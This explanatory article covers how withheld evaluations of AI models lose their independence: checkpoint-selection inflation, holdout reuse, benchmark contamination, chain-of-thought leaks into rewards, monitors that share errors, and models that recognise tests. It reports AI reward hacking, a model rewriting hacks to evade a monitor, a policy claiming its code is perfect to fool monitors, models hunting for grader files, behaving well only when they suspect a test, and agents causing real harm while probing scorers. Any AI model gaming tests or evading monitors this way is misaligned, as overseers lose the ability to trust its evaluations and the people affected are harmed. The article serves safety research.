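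OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. A dedicated test should make sycophancy easier to catch, but testers will still need to look for problems that no existing evaluation measures.

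## How a withheld evaluation loses its independence

Keeping an evaluation out of the reward does not guarantee its independence from training. Developers who choose checkpoints by a withheld score are optimising that score, though much less intensively than training optimises the reward. Test questions and monitoring signals can accidentally leak into training. Some evaluators share the reward's errors from the start, and a capable policy may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

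### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Suppose developers test 100 checkpoints on 500 questions, and every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 50%. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring checkpoint appears about 5.6 points more accurate than it is.

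In practice the scores are not independent, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. If the questions happen to be easy, every score goes up and the ranking stays the same. Only luck that differs between checkpoints inflates the winner's score. The table gives the average inflation, in percentage points, when any two checkpoints agree on a certain share of questions (both right or both wrong):

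| Checkpoints tested | Agree on 50% of questions | Agree on 75% | Agree on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Checkpoints from a single run are probably closer to the last column. Inflation of one or two points can still hide a small decline or make a useless change look helpful. Choosing the top-scoring checkpoint does no harm here, since all the checkpoints are equally good, but its score is too high. Retesting it on new questions would correct that.

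New questions of the same kind don't correct an evaluation's systematic errors. If the raters in a withheld evaluation prefer longer answers, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint favours checkpoints that write longer answers, however many questions the developers use. This selection is best-of-n applied to whole policies, with the withheld score as the proxy reward. A single choice among 100 checkpoints is mild optimisation compared with thousands of training updates, but developers may repeat the choice for every value of β, reward design and training run.

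### When each result shapes the next attempt

Inflation can grow much faster when developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition in which entrants predict hidden 0-or-1 labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of these for each label. The kept submissions match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

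By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions scored on 4,000 labels would give the vote an apparent accuracy of about 57% and the best single submission about 52%, even though neither is better than guessing. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the vote did no better than chance on 8,000 labels that the leaderboard had not used. A development team does something similar, usually without meaning to, when it keeps every small change that raised the withheld score and then combines them.

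Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain the danger of reusing a withheld evaluation by counting how much information its results reveal to developers. With 10,000 questions, the chance that a checkpoint chosen in advance scores more than 3 points above its true accuracy is less than one in 65 million. If developers have already seen k yes-or-no results from the same questions, there are 2^k possible sequences of results, and each could have led them to a different checkpoint. The chance of a misleading score could then be up to 2^k times higher. After 20 results the upper limit on that chance is 1.6%, and after 26 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee. A score reported to one decimal place can reveal about as much as 10 yes-or-no results.

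This is a worst case, but it suggests a remedy, which is to release less information about the withheld results.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that sits between the developers and the holdout (the examples they keep out of training). The developers can examine the training set freely, but they can query the holdout only through the algorithm:

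1. The developers submit a measure to check, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The algorithm calculates its average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training average. The developers learn only that the two are close.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
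5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, so no single holdout example can affect them much, and developers can't gradually tailor a model to particular examples. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the algorithm can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, and proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

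The proven guarantee requires more examples than most evaluations of language models have. Suppose developers want 100 answers, all accurate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If they fixed all 100 queries in advance, about 1,700 examples would be enough. If queries depend on earlier answers, the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove requires about 5.5 million examples, even with a budget of one. The method may work with far fewer, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

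The first estimate need not come from a training set, because the theorem holds for any source. Developers could therefore use the win rate that their reward model predicts and have the algorithm reveal human judgements only when they differ from that prediction. The budget would run out quickly if the policy was over-optimising, which is when developers most need the evaluation.

### The Ladder

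Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old best. With a step of one point and a best score of 60%, a submission that scores 60.6% leaves the display at 60%, while one that scores 61.4% changes it to 61%.

Scores can't rise above 100%, so the displayed score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are, which limits what entrants can learn from it. With k submissions and n examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), ignoring smaller factors, while an ordinary leaderboard's error under the attack described above grows like √(k/n). A practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, requiring a new score to beat the previous best by more than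 roughly one standard error.

The limit applies to each entrant separately, so someone with several accounts can learn more. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams that use the same withheld evaluation and tell each other what they learn would have the same effect.

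Another drawback of the Ladder is that it reports only improvements, so developers cannot use it to tell whether a policy's true reward has levelled off or is collapsing. It can help them choose a checkpoint, but they need a separate measurement to see how far the policy has declined since its best point.

### Why reuse has often done little harm

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality prediction contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few changes of place among the top 10. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, so the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm to the rankings, but not that it was necessary in this competition.

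Later studies found the same thing more widely. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models that did better on the old set still did better on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than to repeated use of the old test set.

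Blum and Hardt suggest why reusing a test may be harmless. Someone who uses the test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last is in effect following their Ladder algorithm. Reuse also does less harm when the models are similar, as the table of checkpoints showed.

These results are reassuring about sampling noise, but less so about flawed measures. In an image competition, matching the correct labels is nearly the same as meeting the organisers' goal. A withheld evaluation of a chatbot, however, may reward confident mistakes or flattery, and repeatedly selecting models by their scores can favour those faults even when the question set is too large to overfit.

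The usual precaution is to keep a final evaluation that nobody uses to choose between models. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that frequent adjustment in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it, and describes how it tries to avoid this. When staff find a problem through an audit or deployment monitoring, they build a simple, fixed test that recreates it and develop a fix against that test, using training data from a third source. They keep the original audits and monitoring out of this process so they can use them to check whether the fix works more generally.

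Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings still influence training indirectly. It has deliberately left some problems unfixed, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it has not investigated their causes well enough to fix them in a principled way.

### Test questions in the training data

An evaluation loses its independence if the policy has already seen the answers, even if the policy never learns from the scores. Researchers call this contamination. It is hard to avoid when the test is public, because developers train language models on huge collections of text and code from the internet.

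SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bugs in 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the project's code, and must write a repair that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of this benchmark. For each task, the researchers gave GPT-5 the description, tests and official repair, and had it question another model for up to 15 turns to find out what that model remembered. They examined GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found strong contamination in all three:

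- GPT-5.2 reproduced an official repair from a short fragment of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the code beneath it.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its repair when given only the task's identification number.

A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions did not give away too much. The examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much of the models' scores came from memory.

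The audit also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

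Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added this parameter. A programmer who had never seen the original fix could have fixed the bug correctly and still failed the tests.

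About 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) had faults of this kind. If models could pass these tasks only through memory or a lucky guess, a model without either could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have measured exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

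OpenAI recommends using tests that experts write privately, putting public test sets behind passwords, and filtering training data for canary strings, which are distinctive text that authors add to test files so that developers can find and exclude copies. Replacing one public benchmark with another has not worked well so far. OpenAI first suggested switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

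### Withheld signals that reach the reward

A leak can also occur inside the training system. Anthropic intended to keep the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview away from the code that calculated rewards, but a technical error gave that code access to it in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which could then reward reasoning for how it looked. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

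Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two further cases (CoT stands for chain of thought). An earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Training also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

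Nobody knows how much these leaks changed the models. Anthropic says the larger leak may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. Ryan, a Redwood author, suspects that ordinary training has more influence than the leaks on how much Anthropic's models write down, because models sometimes do their thinking in the final answer, which graders see. Golechha, Black and Bloom found in UK AISI's coding experiments that a KL penalty can also change the reasoning, even when no grader reads it.

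One of Anthropic's tests suggests that the damage depends on how much feedback the model gets from the evaluation. Staff took transcripts of reward hacks that the company's training monitor reliably detected, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to treat it as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts per hack, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor, but the test shows what could happen if the monitor's verdicts leaked into training.

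Redwood Research proposes two simple checks for leaks. The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes contained the error, the chance of missing it would be about one in 4,000. This would not have worked for the smaller leak, because a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one sample in 10,000 requires reading about 30,000 random samples. The second check is to change a response's reasoning, leave the rest alone and see whether the reward changes. Developers can automate this and run it on every training environment, so it is better suited to rare errors.

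### Evaluators that share the reward's errors

Keeping an evaluation secret does not help if it has the same flaws as the reward, as when heuristics passed EvilGenie's hidden tests.

Learned evaluators have similar problems. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. It found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once a policy had been optimised against one of them. Combining models reduced over-optimisation because a response had to satisfy all of them. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because on some hacks every member made the same mistake.

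For the same reason, a withheld evaluator should probably start from a different pretrained model than the reward model and learn from different raters. The two could still share errors that are common in human writing.

Anthropic found a likely case of a shared error when it tested its training monitor on known reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to treat them as severe. One hack it could not reliably detect was a response that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted the answer. Comparing the grader with the monitor would therefore not have revealed the problem.

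#### Does training against one monitor weaken another?

Even if two evaluators begin with different errors, training against one could produce behaviour that fools both. Preliminary experiments tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, on programming tasks it could pass by hard-coding the answers to a visible test. The model earned a reward for passing and lost some of it if one monitor flagged the response as suspicious. The other monitors took no part in training.

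The researchers used a weaker and a stronger language model as monitors. Some versions read only the final output, and others also read the reasoning. The researchers also used two probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect deception or reward hacking. The probes always ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, so they could become less accurate only if the text changed.

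The results depended on which monitor the researchers trained against:

| Monitor used in training | Effect on the other monitors |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | Hacks also looked less suspicious to its other version, and the probes became less accurate |
| Stronger language model | Most became better at telling hacks from honest code |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors became clearly less accurate |

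The policy rarely fooled the stronger monitor. When it did, even slightly, its hacks tended to look less suspicious to the other monitors too, as one would expect if the strongest monitor is the hardest to fool.

In one run, the policy trained against the weaker monitor learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weaker monitors accepted this. The stronger monitor did not, but it also rated the policy's honest code as more suspicious because that code came with the same claims, and its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes became useless because they flagged everything the policy wrote as suspicious.

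If hacks look less suspicious than before but still more suspicious than honest code, a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold will miss them, but lowering the threshold fixes this. If hacks and honest code look equally suspicious, no threshold will work. In these experiments, the first failure seemed to spread between monitors more readily than the second, so developers may be able to fix a failing monitor by recalibrating it on new examples from the trained policy.

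These findings come from one small model in one environment, with few runs and wide margins of error. They show that a monitor can become less accurate even if none of its verdicts enter the reward, but the pattern could differ for other models. Most of the monitors also became slightly less accurate when the researchers trained the policy without any monitor, probably because the policy's responses had changed.

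#### Measuring what an evaluator misses

Developers can test an evaluation by planting known faults in copies of a model. For example, they could fine-tune copies to flatter users in 5%, 10% or 50% of conversations, then see at which rates the evaluation detects the flattery. If it misses a planted fault, a good result for the real policy is weak evidence that the policy lacks that fault. This method can't measure how well the evaluation detects faults that nobody thought to plant.

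They must also decide which signals to use in training and which to withhold. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for being more open to training on some measures of good behaviour while keeping others for evaluation. It suggests that training against sufficiently strong and varied measures may be safe. The Qwen results partly fit this, since training against the stronger monitor did the least damage to the others.

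The timing of the checks involves a similar compromise. In the Qwen experiments, monitors usually deteriorated gradually, so developers have a better chance of noticing the decline if they check several times during training. But if developers keep changing the run until the withheld monitors look good again, they are optimising against those monitors.

### Policies that recognise the test

The last problem is that a policy may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested than it does in real use. This can happen even when the evaluation is secret, accurate and independent of the reward. Suppose a policy misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluation will show a misbehaviour rate of 2%. Adding more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

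Reinforcement learning could encourage this recognition. Some kind of grader determines the policy's reward on every task, so the policy can benefit from working out what the grader checks. In transcripts from a late checkpoint of one experimental run, the model often reasoned about a "grader". It tried to find the grader in a wide range of environments, sometimes by searching for files with "grade" in their names.

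OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (a model's awareness that it is being evaluated) had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. OpenAI has since said that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on observed behaviour.

Counting how often a model mentions a test can underestimate how often it suspects one. According to *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Mythos Preview's internal activity during behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, the tools indicated that the model suspected a test but had not written this in its reasoning. The figure depends on how well the tools read the model's activations. It also can't be compared directly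 with the 20.6%, because the models, tests and methods differed.

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, so awareness of the test doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Changing the model's awareness and observing its behaviour gives stronger evidence. In one set of alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned an evaluation in more than 80% of transcripts and almost never misbehaved, but misbehaviour reappeared when the tester suppressed this awareness. Removing the features that had given the tests away solved the problem only briefly, because the model began to recognise the tests by other features.

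A model's interest in how it is tested can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

A policy can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. In its reasoning, it repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. More realistic tests would not prevent this kind of error, and could make it more likely if models learn that realistic situations are often tests.

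Developers have several partial remedies. They can build tests from real conversations and tasks instead of invented scenarios, and use interpretability tools to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested. They can also compare the model's behaviour when it does and doesn't seem suspicious, although the situations that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways.

Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios. Anthropic reports that it saw the most concerning behaviour from early versions of Mythos Preview during complex internal use, not in its evaluation suite. But with this approach, developers discover the problem only after they have started using the model.
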